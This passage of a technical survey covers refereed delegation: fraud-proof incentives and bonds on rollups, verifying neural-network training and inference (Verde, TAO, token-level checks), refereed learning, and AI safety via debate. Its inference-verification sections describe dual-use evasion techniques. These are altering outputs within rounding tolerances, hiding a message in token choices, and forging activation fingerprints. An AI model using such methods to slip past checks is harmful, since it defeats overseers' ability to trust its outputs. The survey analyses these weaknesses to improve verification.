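2. The program on the ledger decides at random whether to hold a test and, if so, picks one of the N registered validators.
3. That validator must send the two hashes directly below the state root before a deadline.
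4. The program hashes them together and compares the result with the root. If they match, the validator passes. If they differ, a dispute begins, because either the proposer or the validator has the wrong state. A validator that sends nothing pays a fine.

A validator that stops checking saves the cost c of each check. If the program holds a test with probability π and the fine is F, the validator can expect to lose πF/N per claim. Staying attentive is therefore worthwhile if

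c ≤ πF/N.

With ten validators, a cost of 14 cents and a fine of $498, the program needs to test only 0.28 percent of claims. That is about two tests every five days, and each validator would face one about every 75 days. Validators still have an incentive to check even if the proposer can manipulate the random choice to avoid a test whenever it cheats, because the tests on honest claims keep them watching and they notice the false one.

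However, the two hashes are the same for everyone, so a lazy validator could buy them from a diligent one. Ten registered validators might then depend on a single machine. The fine also gives nobody a reason to register, so the rollup still has to pay fees that cover the $600 a month. Lee also acknowledges that a validator may know the correct state and still be unable to produce a valid fraud proof.

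### Paying two provers to betray each other

Kong and colleagues assume that each prover wants to maximise its payment minus the cost of its work. They don't assume that either prover is honest. In their *Minimal Refereed Mechanism*, two provers run the same program, and each privately sends the verifier the output, the running time and a commitment to the whole computation. If the reports agree, the verifier pays each prover the cost of the computation plus a bonus. If they differ, it runs a dispute protocol, then pays the winner a larger amount and the loser nothing.

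Suppose running the program costs 100, taking part in a dispute costs at most 1, and the bonus is 10. Alice and Bob are each paid 110 if their reports match. If the reports differ, whoever survives the dispute is paid 222, twice the sum of all three figures. Alice and Bob could agree to send the same invented report and earn 110 each without doing any work. But if Alice secretly runs the program and reports the truth, she receives 222 and spends at most 101, so she earns at least 121. Bob can reason the same way, so neither can rely on the other to keep the agreement.

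Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, the only equilibrium is for both provers to do the computation honestly. The verifier then only has to compare their two reports. The proof holds even if the dispute protocol gives an arbitrary verdict when both provers lie. An honest prover also profits when its opponent is irrational.

The result fails if one person controls both provers. In the example, that person would earn 220 by sending the same lie twice and at most 122 by having one prover betray the other. Kong and colleagues also assume that Alice and Bob cannot make a binding agreement to share their payments later, which is a strong assumption on a blockchain, where a program on the ledger can enforce such an agreement. The provers in the model also care only about the verifier's payments, but a payment of 222 would not persuade a prover to give up a false result that let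 it steal a billion dollars.

### Rewards from forfeited bonds

A rollup could pay its defenders out of a dishonest proposer's deposit, but the proposer may collect that reward itself by disputing its own false claim from a second account before anyone else does. When the claim fails, the second account recovers the deposit. The proposer has delayed withdrawals at little cost, and an honest challenger that did the same work gets nothing. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) credits an earlier paper by Lee with identifying this weakness in rollup dispute games.

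For this reason, Arbitrum gives defenders only 1 percent of the forfeited bonds and sends the rest to its treasury. Even so, 1 percent of the 3,600 ETH bond on a false claim is 36 ETH, which at $2,000 per ETH would cover Lee's $600 a month for ten years. Arbitrum also pays active proposers interest on their bonds, at the 3 to 4 percent a year they could have earned by staking on Ethereum. It does not reimburse their computing costs, which it considers negligible. In its tests, the most demanding part of a dispute cost about $2.50 on a rented server.

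Lee, Nguyen and Lee studied whether any reward rule could meet two goals. An honest challenger that disputes a fraud should not lose money on average, and the proposer and its accomplices should always lose at least a fixed share of the deposit. In their model, the protocol pays part of the deposit to the winning challengers and burns the rest. If only one challenger can win, the outcome depends on who decides which challenge comes first:

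- If the proposer sells priority, an accomplice can outbid everyone, because its payment goes back to the proposer. Honest challengers lose whatever they spent on finding the fraud.
- If independent block builders sell priority, competing challengers bid away almost the entire reward. What is left does not cover the winner's earlier costs.
- If the order is random, each of N challengers wins with probability 1/N. The reward must therefore be at least N times the cost of finding the fraud, plus the cost of one dispute. With enough challengers, no deposit of a given size can pay for this.

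Both goals are achievable if every valid challenge earns an equal share. Suppose each challenge costs at most c, the proposer has A accomplices among the challengers, and the attackers must lose at least a share η of the deposit D. The condition is

D ≥ cA/(1 − η).

If each challenger's cost is $1,000, 20 of the challengers are the attackers' accomplices, and the attackers must lose 90 percent of their deposit, then the deposit must be at least $200,000. With 100 challengers in all, the protocol pays out half the deposit, or $1,000 each. The accomplices get back $20,000, so the attackers lose $180,000. With 200 challengers, the protocol pays out the whole deposit and the attackers lose the same amount. With more than 200, the deposit has to grow with the number of challengers.

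These conditions are stricter than those of the one-honest guarantee. Lee and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the challengers are accomplices, although an adversary can register as many accounts as it can afford. Their first goal applies only when fraud has occurred, so a challenger that checks honest claims for years still loses money, and the reward alone does not solve the verifier's dilemma. Lee and colleagues also model a single round of challenges, whereas BoLD and Dave have many. They classify both protocols as single-winner designs because the rules reject duplicate moves.

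### Exhausting the defender

The proof that an honest participant wins does not allow for it running out of money. Nehab and colleagues therefore define an honest player as an amount of resources, not as a person. An adversary that cannot win an argument about the computation can try to use up these resources. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* describes three ways to do this when the defender must answer every false claim at once:

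- **Machines.** The adversary can invent its states, while the defender has to compute the correct ones. If the adversary can afford more false claims than the defender has computers, a false claim may win.
- **Space on the ledger.** Every false claim forces the defender to pay for more transactions. A large attack also pushes up fees, and an adversary that produces blocks itself can include its own moves without paying them.
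- **Deposits.** In a dispute with several levels, a false claim at one level can force the defender to put down another deposit at the next.

Larger deposits make all three attacks more expensive, but they also exclude defenders with little money. Suppose the computing and fees for one dispute cost $1,000, and the defender should never need more than a tenth of what the attacker spends. The lowest of three levels then needs a deposit of $10,000, the middle one $100,000 and the top one $1 million. Giving the defender a hundredfold advantage would raise the top deposit to $1 billion.

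Arbitrum One requires deposits of 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH at successive levels of a dispute. Arbitrum says it chose a *resource ratio* of ten, so that defending against a $1 billion attack would take about $100 million in bonds. But the 3,600 ETH an attacker stakes at the top level is only 6.5 times the 555 ETH a defender has to stake at the next. Defenders get their bonds back after they win, but they have about 6.4 days to respond to a false claim. Strangers can pool their funds in a contract to raise the money.

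### How large a bond should be

In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup works out the best bond for a single-level version of BoLD. Here T is the adversary's total budget, not the number of steps. B is the bond for posting a claim, and P is what the defender pays to defeat one false claim by following a single path of the dispute to its end.

The adversary can post at most T/B false claims. The defender pays P for each and puts down one bond of its own, so it needs at most

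C = (T/B)P + B.

A small bond lets the adversary post many claims, while a large one is expensive for the defender itself. The derivative of C with respect to B is 1 − TP/B², which is zero when B² = TP. The bond that minimises the defender's cost, and the cost itself, are therefore

B = √(TP) and C = 2√(TP).

Shoup estimates P from the fees that Ethereum charges for computation, which it measures in *gas*. One path takes 26 bisections at 500,000 gas each, plus 300,000 gas to check a succinct proof of the last step. At his assumed gas price, one path costs about 1.3 ETH. Against an adversary with 3 million ETH, the best bond is about 2,000 ETH, and the defender needs about 4,000 ETH in all. The adversary needs 750 times as much. If the adversary's budget quadruples, the defender's cost only doubles.

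But fees could rise sharply during an attack. If the bond stayed at 2,000 ETH and P rose fourfold to 5.2 ETH, the defender would need 9,800 ETH to defeat the same 1,500 false claims.

The formula also requires the designers to guess the adversary's budget. Shoup describes an alternative in which the first claim needs a bond of P, the second 2P, the third 3P, and so on. N false claims then cost the adversary about N²P/2 in bonds. The defender's cost rises to 2√(2TP), or about 5,600 ETH in the example, but the normal bond is only 1.3 ETH.

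Nehab and colleagues, who designed Dave, reach much less favourable figures for the systems their rivals have built. They estimate that a defender of three-level BoLD needs about 15 percent of what the attacker spends, and that a defender of Optimism needs at least 51 percent. For an attack with 3 million ETH, the estimates are:

| Design | Source | Bond (ETH) | Other funds the defender needs (ETH) |
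|---|---|---:|---:|
| Dave | Nehab and colleagues | 3 | 7 |
| BoLD, one level | Nehab and colleagues | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| BoLD, one level | Shoup | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| BoLD, three levels | Nehab and colleagues | 3,600 | 461,539 |
| Optimism | Nehab and colleagues | – | about 1.5 million, including bonds |

Each side is assessing a rival's design. Nehab and colleagues work on Cartesi's protocols, and Shoup published his note on Arbitrum's research forum. They agree on the total for one-level BoLD, so they mainly disagree about which version to compare with Dave. Shoup considers the three-level version an unfair comparison because, unlike Dave, it does not rely on succinct proofs. But his 4,000 ETH figure does not apply to the BoLD described in Arbitrum's FAQ, which has three levels of bonds.

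Shoup also argues that Dave's 3 ETH bond is too low to prevent deliberate delays. In the version with ten-hour rounds, a single false claim adds 42 hours to the normal one-week wait, even without censorship. If users were trying to withdraw all of the roughly 1 million ETH in Arbitrum One's bridge, they would lose about 240 ETH in interest at 5 percent a year. In a later reply, he calculated that the loss for an average week of withdrawals would be only 1.4 ETH, so the bond is sufficient on ordinary days. It is not sufficient when a large sum is waiting to leave, since delaying a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH would cost its owner about 24 ETH.

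### Bidding wars for space on the ledger

An attacker can also bribe the parties who build Ethereum's blocks to leave out the defender's moves. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* studies this attack, which the defender can counter by offering a higher fee, so that the two sides bid against each other.

Suppose the defender must get m moves onto the ledger within R rounds, with one block in each. It can divide its budget into m equal parts and offer one part in every round until all its moves are through. To stop it, the attacker must match this offer in all but m − 1 rounds. The attacker therefore needs at least

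(R − m + 1)/m

times the defender's budget. *Economic Censorship Games*, an online calculator for the paper's formulas, gives this as the exact threshold in the model with a single block proposer. It uses 49,000 rounds as an example, which is just under a week of Ethereum's twelve-second blocks. If the defender has to make 40 moves, the attacker needs about 1,224 times its budget. An attacker with 3 million ETH could then defeat a defender with less than about 2,450 ETH. If one move were enough, the defender would need only about 61 ETH.

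Shortening the challenge period reduces this advantage almost in proportion. According to *Cont*, a post in a discussion about shorter periods on the forum of the rollup-monitoring site L2BEAT, defenders get their bonds back but not the fees they paid to overcome censorship, so they will probably need a much larger advantage against censorship than against attacks that only tie up their bonds.

Delays are a greater danger for a rollup that settles its disputes on another rollup. If the operator that orders transactions there goes offline or censors a player, each move may have to wait 24 hours before it can bypass the operator. Arbitrum calculates that a 50-move dispute could then take 50 days longer. It added a *delay buffer*, which shortens the wait after repeated delays. With reasonable settings, the operator can cause about two full days of delay before the wait is shortened.

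### Rollups in operation

By mid-2025, BoLD was in use on Arbitrum One, where anyone may post a claim or challenge one. Arbitrum recommended against opening its smaller rollup, Nova, in the same way. Nova held about $46 million, compared with $17 billion on Arbitrum One. At $2,000 per ETH, a single bond of 3,600 ETH would equal about 16 percent of Nova's holdings, and few people would have reason to risk that much to protect it. A lower bond would make delay attacks cheap. Nova already relied on at least one honest member of a committee to supply its data, so Arbitrum proposed to rely on the committee for validation as well.

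There is little evidence from real disputes about how well these incentives work. In 2025, a commenter on Shoup's note remarked that the bisection game was "really not happening". The bonds may be deterring attackers, but the lack of disputes also means that the defenders' software and their ability to raise money have hardly been tested under pressure.

In 2024, the rollup Kroma published an account of the first successful challenge on its main network. Lee cites the incident as a case of a misconfigured virtual machine and uses it to show that a validator who knows the correct state can still lose a dispute. An attention test would not have examined the part of the system that failed.

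### One proof instead of a game

A defender can avoid a long dispute by proving its entire claim with one succinct proof, called a *validity proof* in this setting. Shoup estimated what this would cost Arbitrum One, which posts a claim every hour covering fewer than 15,000 blocks. In April 2025, proving an average Ethereum block cost about 9 cents. Arbitrum's blocks are smaller and would cost about 1 cent each to prove, so a proof of the whole claim would cost about $150. Shoup multiplied this by ten to be safe and got less than 0.8 ETH, including the fee for checking the proof.

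He proposes a hybrid protocol. The defender plays the interactive game against a few false claims, but once there are about ten, it posts a validity proof that defeats them all. The bond would be 0.16 ETH, and the defender would never need more than 1.8 ETH, whatever the adversary's budget. A simpler version skips the game and requires a proof as soon as anyone challenges a claim, with a bond of at least 0.8 ETH.

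A rollup could also prove every claim in advance and accept it without a challenge period. At 0.8 ETH an hour, this would cost about $14 million a year. The hybrid costs almost nothing while nobody lies, but users still have to wait a week, because an adversary could censor the challenge or the proof. The result also depends on the proof software being correct. Shoup suggests that if a rollup does not fully trust this software, it could let a security council correct mistakes, but this also requires time in case an adversary censors the council's response.

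Some rollups have started to move in this direction. According to a reply to Shoup's note, the rollup BOB uses a hybrid called Kailua on its main network. A party using Kailua needs only one fixed-size bond, however many claims it posts, and different machines can each prove part of a long claim. Lee and colleagues also mention OP Succinct Lite, a 2025 system that brings validity proofs to disputes on rollups built with Optimism's software.

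When a single proof settles the dispute, an attacker can no longer exhaust the defender with thousands of matches, but challengers must race for the reward. Lee and colleagues point out that a dishonest proposer knows about its fraud before anyone else, so it can prepare the proof that exposes it in advance and submit it from a second account as soon as the dispute period opens. The false claim is still defeated, but the proposer recovers the reward, and honest challengers that bought hardware and started proving earn nothing.

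## Checking machine-learning work

A client that pays a provider to train a neural network may want to know whether the provider carried out the agreed training, with the agreed data and settings, and whether the resulting model is any good. These questions are separate because a provider can follow its instructions exactly and return a poor model if the client chose bad data, or cut corners and still return a good one. The client can use refereed delegation to answer the first question, both for training and for *inference* (running a finished model on new input). The second needs a different protocol, because the client has no program that computes the right answers.

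### From a training run to one operator

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. Training adjusts a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output. Each training step runs a batch of examples through the network, calculates how each weight contributed to the errors, and changes the weights slightly. The state after a step consists of the weights and some running averages used by the *optimizer*, the rule for changing the weights. A training run therefore has a trace like any other program. But each state may fill many gigabytes, and graphics processors (GPUs) perform thousands of operations at once, so bisecting the run down to a single processor instruction would be impractical. Verde instead narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one *operator* in that step, such as a matrix multiplication.

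Even hashing every state takes too long. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one hash took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 computer, so hashing after each of 160,000 steps would take four weeks. Instead, the provers save a fixed number N of evenly spaced checkpoints, which divide the run into N pieces, as in k-way splitting. In each round of a dispute, the provers rerun only the piece where they first disagree and save N new checkpoints within it. They repeat this until the piece is a single step.

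With 20 checkpoints, a prover in a 160,000-step run saves its state every 8,000 steps. In a dispute, it reruns 8,000 steps, then 400, then 20. That is 8,420 steps, or 5.3 percent of the run. With 100 checkpoints, it reruns 1,600 steps and then 16, or 1.01 percent. In general, the share is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1),

which is under 6 percent for N = 20 and under 1.1 percent for N = 100. The price is storage. For the weights of the 8-billion-weight model alone, 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take a few terabytes. The optimizer's averages are twice as large as the weights, so saving them as well triples these amounts.

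Once the provers have isolated a step, they list its operators in an agreed order. The record for each operator states what it does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The root of a Merkle tree over these records also serves as the checkpoint hash in the first phase, so a prover cannot change its account of the step later. The verifier finds the first record on which the provers differ and asks both to reveal it. What it does next depends on the difference:

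- **The operator or its connections differ.** The verifier looks at the model the client specified and sees who is right.
- **An input differs.** If the input came from the previous checkpoint, only the honest prover can supply a Merkle proof for it. If it came from an earlier operator, the provers have already agreed on that operator's record, which contains the correct hash.
- **An output differs.** The verifier obtains the inputs and recomputes that operator alone.

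The largest operator in most language models can be split into pieces that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that the verifier needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the model.

That is little for a laptop but a lot for a program on a blockchain. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Verde as unsuitable for direct use in smart contracts because the verifier must hold the whole program and multiply large matrices. Ethereum also has no built-in floating-point arithmetic. The opML system handles this by translating the disputed part of the network into simple processor instructions, which a blockchain can check.

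### Why honest machines disagree

An honest prover can lose a dispute over a neural network because its GPU adds numbers in a different order from the verifier's. Computers store most of a network's values as *floating-point* numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, and they round after every operation. The common 32-bit format, FP32, can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 but only even numbers just above it. Take the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and 1:

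- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216, because each addition of 1 is rounded away
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

Each entry in a large matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. A GPU splits that sum among many parallel units, in a way that varies with the chip and the software and can also vary with the *batch size*, the number of requests the GPU is processing together. Splitting the sum differently can change how it is rounded. The resulting differences are tiny, but any difference changes the hash. In a language model, it can also change which word fragment, or *token*, comes next, and everything after it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a model was given one prompt 1,000 times, always chose the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

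Providers can record the cause of most of this variation. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran ordinary inference software repeatedly and got results identical to the last bit whenever the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work among GPUs stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. For other models, the batch size is the only changing number a provider needs to log for each run through the network.

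Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the arithmetic of several NVIDIA GPUs exactly. Most of its tests covered individual blocks of a 4-billion-weight model, but one covered a complete run through the network. With such an emulator, a verifier could recompute a disputed operator without owning the prover's GPU. But two honest provers with different GPUs would still disagree, because each would compute correctly for its own machine.

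### Fixing the order of additions

The second half of Verde is RepOps (Reproducible Operators), a library that makes different GPUs produce the same bits. For a matrix product, RepOps computes many entries in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one after another, always in the same order. It also includes its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines, to control the order of operations inside them.

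This leaves part of the GPU idle. The paper's introduction puts the extra time for large matrix products at under 30 percent, but its benchmarks show about 35 percent on one GPU and 60 to 70 percent on another. For whole models, Arun and colleagues measured:

| Model and task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama, 1 billion weights, inference | A100, 40 GB | 58% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights, training | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
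| Llama, 1 billion weights, training | T4, 16 GB | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, inference | A100, 80 GB | 98% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, fine-tuning | A100, 80 GB | 126% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights, training | A100, 40 GB | 312% |

With 67 percent overhead each, two provers together do about 3.3 times the work of one ordinary training run. Succinct proofs would take far more work. Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000 times the original computation or more, and cite a 125-million-weight network for which proving one training step took about 15 minutes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still puts the overhead for inference at thousands of times the original computation.

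RepOps compares less favorably for the largest models. It works only in FP32, because GPUs follow a common standard less consistently at lower precision, and it supports only programs that run on a single GPU. Developers usually train large models on many GPUs and often use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Switching from 16-bit numbers to FP32 would take extra time and memory, which these percentages don't include.

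*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, from 2024, describes a method that computes at a higher precision and rounds the results, so that small differences usually disappear. Where a value is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and anyone checking the work rounds it the same way. According to Arun and colleagues, training GPT-2 this way takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as normal, which is less extra time than RepOps needs, but produces 18 megabytes of log data per step. The method also fails if a difference is too large for the extra digits to absorb.

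For inference, software can add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version of such software, released by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent. It also reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used inference program, cut the loss to about 34 percent. Cankaya puts the loss for the original version at only about 20 percent, so the measured loss evidently depends on the method of measurement. According to *Vosti* (2026), production software including SGLang, vLLM and DeepSeek's now offers related modes. These make results repeatable on one kind of hardware, whereas RepOps is designed to produce the same result on different kinds.

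### Accepting small differences

Providers could also keep their fast, slightly inconsistent software if the verifier treated two results as equal whenever they were close enough. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system built on exact reproducibility, objects that a simple equality test could then no longer settle disputes. The verifier would have to decide how much difference to allow, and a dishonest provider could alter results by up to that amount.

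*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) narrows a dispute to one operator in much the same way as Verde. In each round, the prover divides the disputed part of the network into pieces, and the challenger picks the first piece whose output differs too much from what the challenger computed. The last operator is judged either against a limit from the theory of rounding errors, which a program can check mechanically, or against thresholds that the designers set by measuring differences among four types of GPU and tripling them for safety. For language models, the measured differences are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limit. But applying the thresholds requires a committee that reruns the operator and votes, and most of its members must be honest. One honest challenger can therefore enforce only the looser, theoretical limit. *OVIG* (2026), a similar design for training,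 also assumes an honest majority.

Yao and colleagues searched for small changes to a network's intermediate values that would let a cheat alter the prediction without exceeding the limits. Under the strict worst-case limit, they could force a chosen wrong answer from the language model BERT-large in up to 58.6 percent of attempts. A tighter theoretical limit, which honest rounding errors very rarely exceed, reduced the success rate to zero for BERT-large and at most 2.4 percent for the larger Qwen3-8B. Under the measured thresholds, none of the 1,250 attempts on each model succeeded, and 1,000 honest runs caused no false alarms.

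These are good results for a system that slows inference by only 0.3 percent, but they cover only one method of attack and single predictions. A cheat producing a long answer gets a new chance at every token, and may need to change only one important word. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) acknowledges the same limit. Its scheme treats changes within the calibrated error budget as rounding noise, and the paper does not claim to detect them.

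A verifier can also check just the text. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider and the verifier share the random seed that determines how the model chooses among likely tokens. The verifier runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass and checks whether it would have chosen the same tokens. When the provider is honest, over 98 percent of the tokens match exactly. If the provider has secretly compressed the weights to 4 bits each, the verifier needs only 300 tokens to distinguish its output from honest output almost perfectly.

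The method works well against a change that affects the whole output, because the evidence accumulates. It is less effective when honest providers use different GPUs, because the verifier must then allow more variation. A slight increase in the randomness of one model's choices was hard to detect under those conditions. A rare, deliberate substitution can also pass as noise. If a provider can choose freely between two tokens at 2 percent of the positions, it can hide a 20-bit message in a 1,000-token answer. Cankaya, who writes about how rival countries could check each other's compliance with limits on AI development, points out that statistical checks can restrict such a channel but not eliminate it. Exact recomputation prevents a provider from hiding a message in the rounding.

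*TOPLOC* (2025) checks a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values. In its experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision, but Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold misses small changes such as compressed weights. They also describe a way around all fingerprints of this kind. A provider can write any text, run it through the correct model and submit the resulting fingerprint. The fingerprint will be genuine even though the model never produced the text.

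### Verde in use

Most of Verde's authors worked at the company Gensyn, which has an interest in promoting the system and is the main source on its use. According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, Verde and RepOps are running in Judge, the company's service for having AI models evaluate other models' output. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* justifies this on the grounds that most such evaluations use closed models whose owners can change them without notice, so nobody can reproduce a verdict reliably. Neither post reports how many evaluations Verde has checked or whether a real dispute has occurred.

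Gensyn also describes a version with one trainer. A blockchain picks one interval between checkpoints at random, and a second provider reruns it. This avoids most of the duplicated work but gives up the guarantee that one honest participant is enough. If a trainer tampers with one interval in 100, an honest checker has a 1 percent chance of noticing, so the penalty must be more than 99 times what the trainer would gain to deter this. The required penalty could be enormous if the trainer is planting a hidden weakness in a valuable model.

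Jin and colleagues also use spot checks, but without a second provider. The provider commits to the network's state at the boundaries of small blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. The client picks some blocks at random, and a secure area of the provider's processor recomputes them, allowing for small rounding differences. The method suits providers that want to keep their weights secret, but the client has to trust the secure hardware, and the checks will probably miss tampering confined to a few blocks.

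All these methods check whether a provider ran the declared model on the declared data. As Gensyn states, Verde doesn't show that the model itself is correct.

### Choosing the better of two models

*Refereed learning* concerns the quality of a model, regardless of how it was produced. Canetti and colleagues study a verifier that compares two models it can run but not inspect. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact. To check a prediction, a laboratory has to make and purify the proteins and examine them with an electron microscope.

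A model's *loss* is its average error on inputs from a distribution that the verifier specifies. In the simplest case, this is the probability of a wrong answer. If at least one of the two provers is honest, a refereed learning protocol guarantees, with probability at least 1 − β, that

loss of the chosen model ≤ α · (loss of the better model) + η.

Here α limits how many times worse the chosen model can be, and η is an additional margin. The hardest version sets η to zero. Suppose one model is wrong on one input in a million and the other on two in a million. If α is below 2, the verifier must reliably choose the first, but a test on a thousand random inputs would probably reveal no mistakes by either.

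The verifier can compare the models using only the inputs on which their answers differ, called the *disagreement set*, because on all other inputs they are both right or both wrong. If the answers are yes or no and one model makes 10 percent more mistakes than the other, the worse model is wrong on at least 52.4 percent of the disagreement set. About 1,200 random inputs from this set are enough to identify the worse model with 95 percent confidence, however many possible inputs there are. Each prover reports what it claims are the true answers for these inputs, and the verifier settles all the provers' disagreements with a single experiment, as in the simpler protocols.

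Random members of the disagreement set are hard to get. If the set is tiny, the verifier will not find them by itself. If the verifier lets a prover choose them, a lying prover will pick inputs on which the worse model happens to be right.

### Samples that neither prover can bias

Canetti and colleagues solve this by first having the provers count the inputs in the disagreement set. Suppose there are eight inputs, numbered 0 to 7, and the models differ on 1, 4 and 6. The correct count is 3, but a dishonest prover claims 4.

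1. The liar must divide its total between inputs 0–3 and 4–7. The true counts are 1 and 2, and it says 2 and 2. The honest prover points to the first half.
2. The liar divides that 2 between inputs 0–1 and 2–3. The true counts are 1 and 0, and it says 1 and 1. The honest prover points to inputs 2–3.
3. The liar says that the models differ on input 2 but not on input 3. The honest prover points to input 2.
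4. The verifier runs both models on input 2. They give the same answer, so the claim is false.

If a claimed total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, so the honest prover can always point out a false count. The procedure takes d rounds for d-bit inputs, even though there are 2^d possible inputs. Unlike sum-check, it has no chance of error, because it relies on an honest opponent instead of random challenges. The verifier doesn't know which prover is honest, so it runs the procedure once for each prover's claim.

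The verifier can now draw a random member of the set. It knows the set has three members, so it picks a random position, say the second, and asks the provers which input is there. The answer is 4. To check this, the verifier uses the counting procedure to confirm that exactly one member comes before 4, then runs both models on input 4. A prover cannot influence the draw because the verifier chose the position. If some inputs are more likely than others, the verifier picks a random number between 0 and 1 and uses cumulative probabilities instead of positions. Canetti and colleagues call this *certifiable sampling*.

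These samples are enough to bring α down to 1 + ε. For ε = 0.1, if the better model is wrong on 100 equally likely inputs, the chosen one is wrong on at most 110. The verifier's work grows with 1/ε² and a fixed power of d.

The guarantee is weaker when mistakes differ in size, as they do for a model that predicts distances. One large error can outweigh thousands of small ones, and a uniformly random draw from the disagreement set would probably miss it. The protocol is therefore more likely to draw inputs where the two predictions are further apart, since at least one of them must be far from the truth.

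In this case, the factor is 3 + ε. If model A has an average error of 1 and model B has one of more than 3, their predictions differ by more than 2 on average. In the reweighted sample, A's average share of the two models' combined error is then less than half, so the verifier can recognise A as the better model. If B's average error is below 3, A's share may exceed half even though A is better, and the verifier may choose B.

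### What the provers have to compute

The honest prover in these protocols may need exponential time. It needs the whole disagreement set to answer the verifier's questions, and without special knowledge of the models it must try all 2^d inputs, which is infeasible when inputs are 100 bits long.

Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol with η = 0 can avoid this. For example, two models might each output "yes" on one secret input and "no" on all others, with the correct answers matching one of them exactly. That model has zero loss, and any multiple of zero is zero, so the verifier must choose it. But the models and the correct answers look identical until someone tries one of the two secret inputs, which takes a number of attempts proportional to 2^d on average. Reading the models' code doesn't remove the problem, because a protocol that worked for all models could also determine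 whether a logical formula can be made true, which researchers believe takes exponential time in the worst case.

Provers can be efficient if they know enough about the models. Suppose each input has 1,000 bits but each model uses only ten, and everyone knows which ten. The provers then need to consider at most 2²⁰ combinations, about a million.

Allowing a small η also avoids the exponential search. The verifier then draws about (1 + 1/ε²)/η ordinary random inputs. The provers run both models on all of them but find the true answer for only about 1 + 1/ε². With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, this means roughly 101,000 inputs and 101 true answers, up to constant factors, which a prover could handle. However, the verifier can no longer reliably distinguish a model that is wrong once in a million cases from one that is wrong twice, which is acceptable for many purposes.

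Even then, the verifier needs a trusted source to answer its one query, such as an experiment or, in AI debate, a person's judgement. It must also be able to choose which input to ask about. Canetti and colleagues show that a verifier given only random examples with their true answers needs at least about 1/η of them. A liar can claim that the worse model is always right, and only an example that model gets wrong can refute the claim.

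With a single prover, an earlier method also requires about 1/η examples with true answers that the prover has not seen. For η = 0.001, the verifier would need roughly a thousand experiments instead of one. The prover also has to hold a separate conversation with each user, which a company may not want to do after paying for an expensive training run. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) removes the conversation. The prover trains the model once and attaches a certificate that any user can check later. A valid certificate shows that, on the user's own data distribution, the model is about as good as one the agreed learning algorithm would have produced, so a bad model can still have a valid certificate if that algorithm was a poor choice.

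## Debate, where human judgement settles the last step

The disputes described so far end with a calculation or a laboratory experiment, but many questions about an AI system's work have no such test. People have to judge whether a contract clause is ambiguous or a medical study has a serious flaw, and they don't have time to judge every sentence an AI system writes. In AI debate, two AI systems narrow their disagreement to one point, and a person decides that point.

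### The game proposed in 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to evaluate directly. The game has five rules:

1. Both systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
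5. One system's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as possible.

In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns and Bob wins. The judge only has to decide whether the passport will arrive in time, not compare beaches, prices or temperatures. Alice isn't allowed to switch her answer to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

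The complete case for an answer is a tree of arguments, objections and replies, far too large for a person to read. A debate follows a single path through it. At each branch, a debater picks the subclaim where its opponent seems weakest, so a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who couldn't evaluate a single professional move can still count the score at the end of a game and see who played better.

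The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim is true, they hope that both systems will learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

### Why optimal debate reaches PSPACE

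To find out what perfect players could achieve, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time and outputs true or false. Which questions H can settle depends on how many statements the debaters make first. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements | What H's verdict establishes | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
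| none | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| one | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round games |
| polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE | games of variable length |

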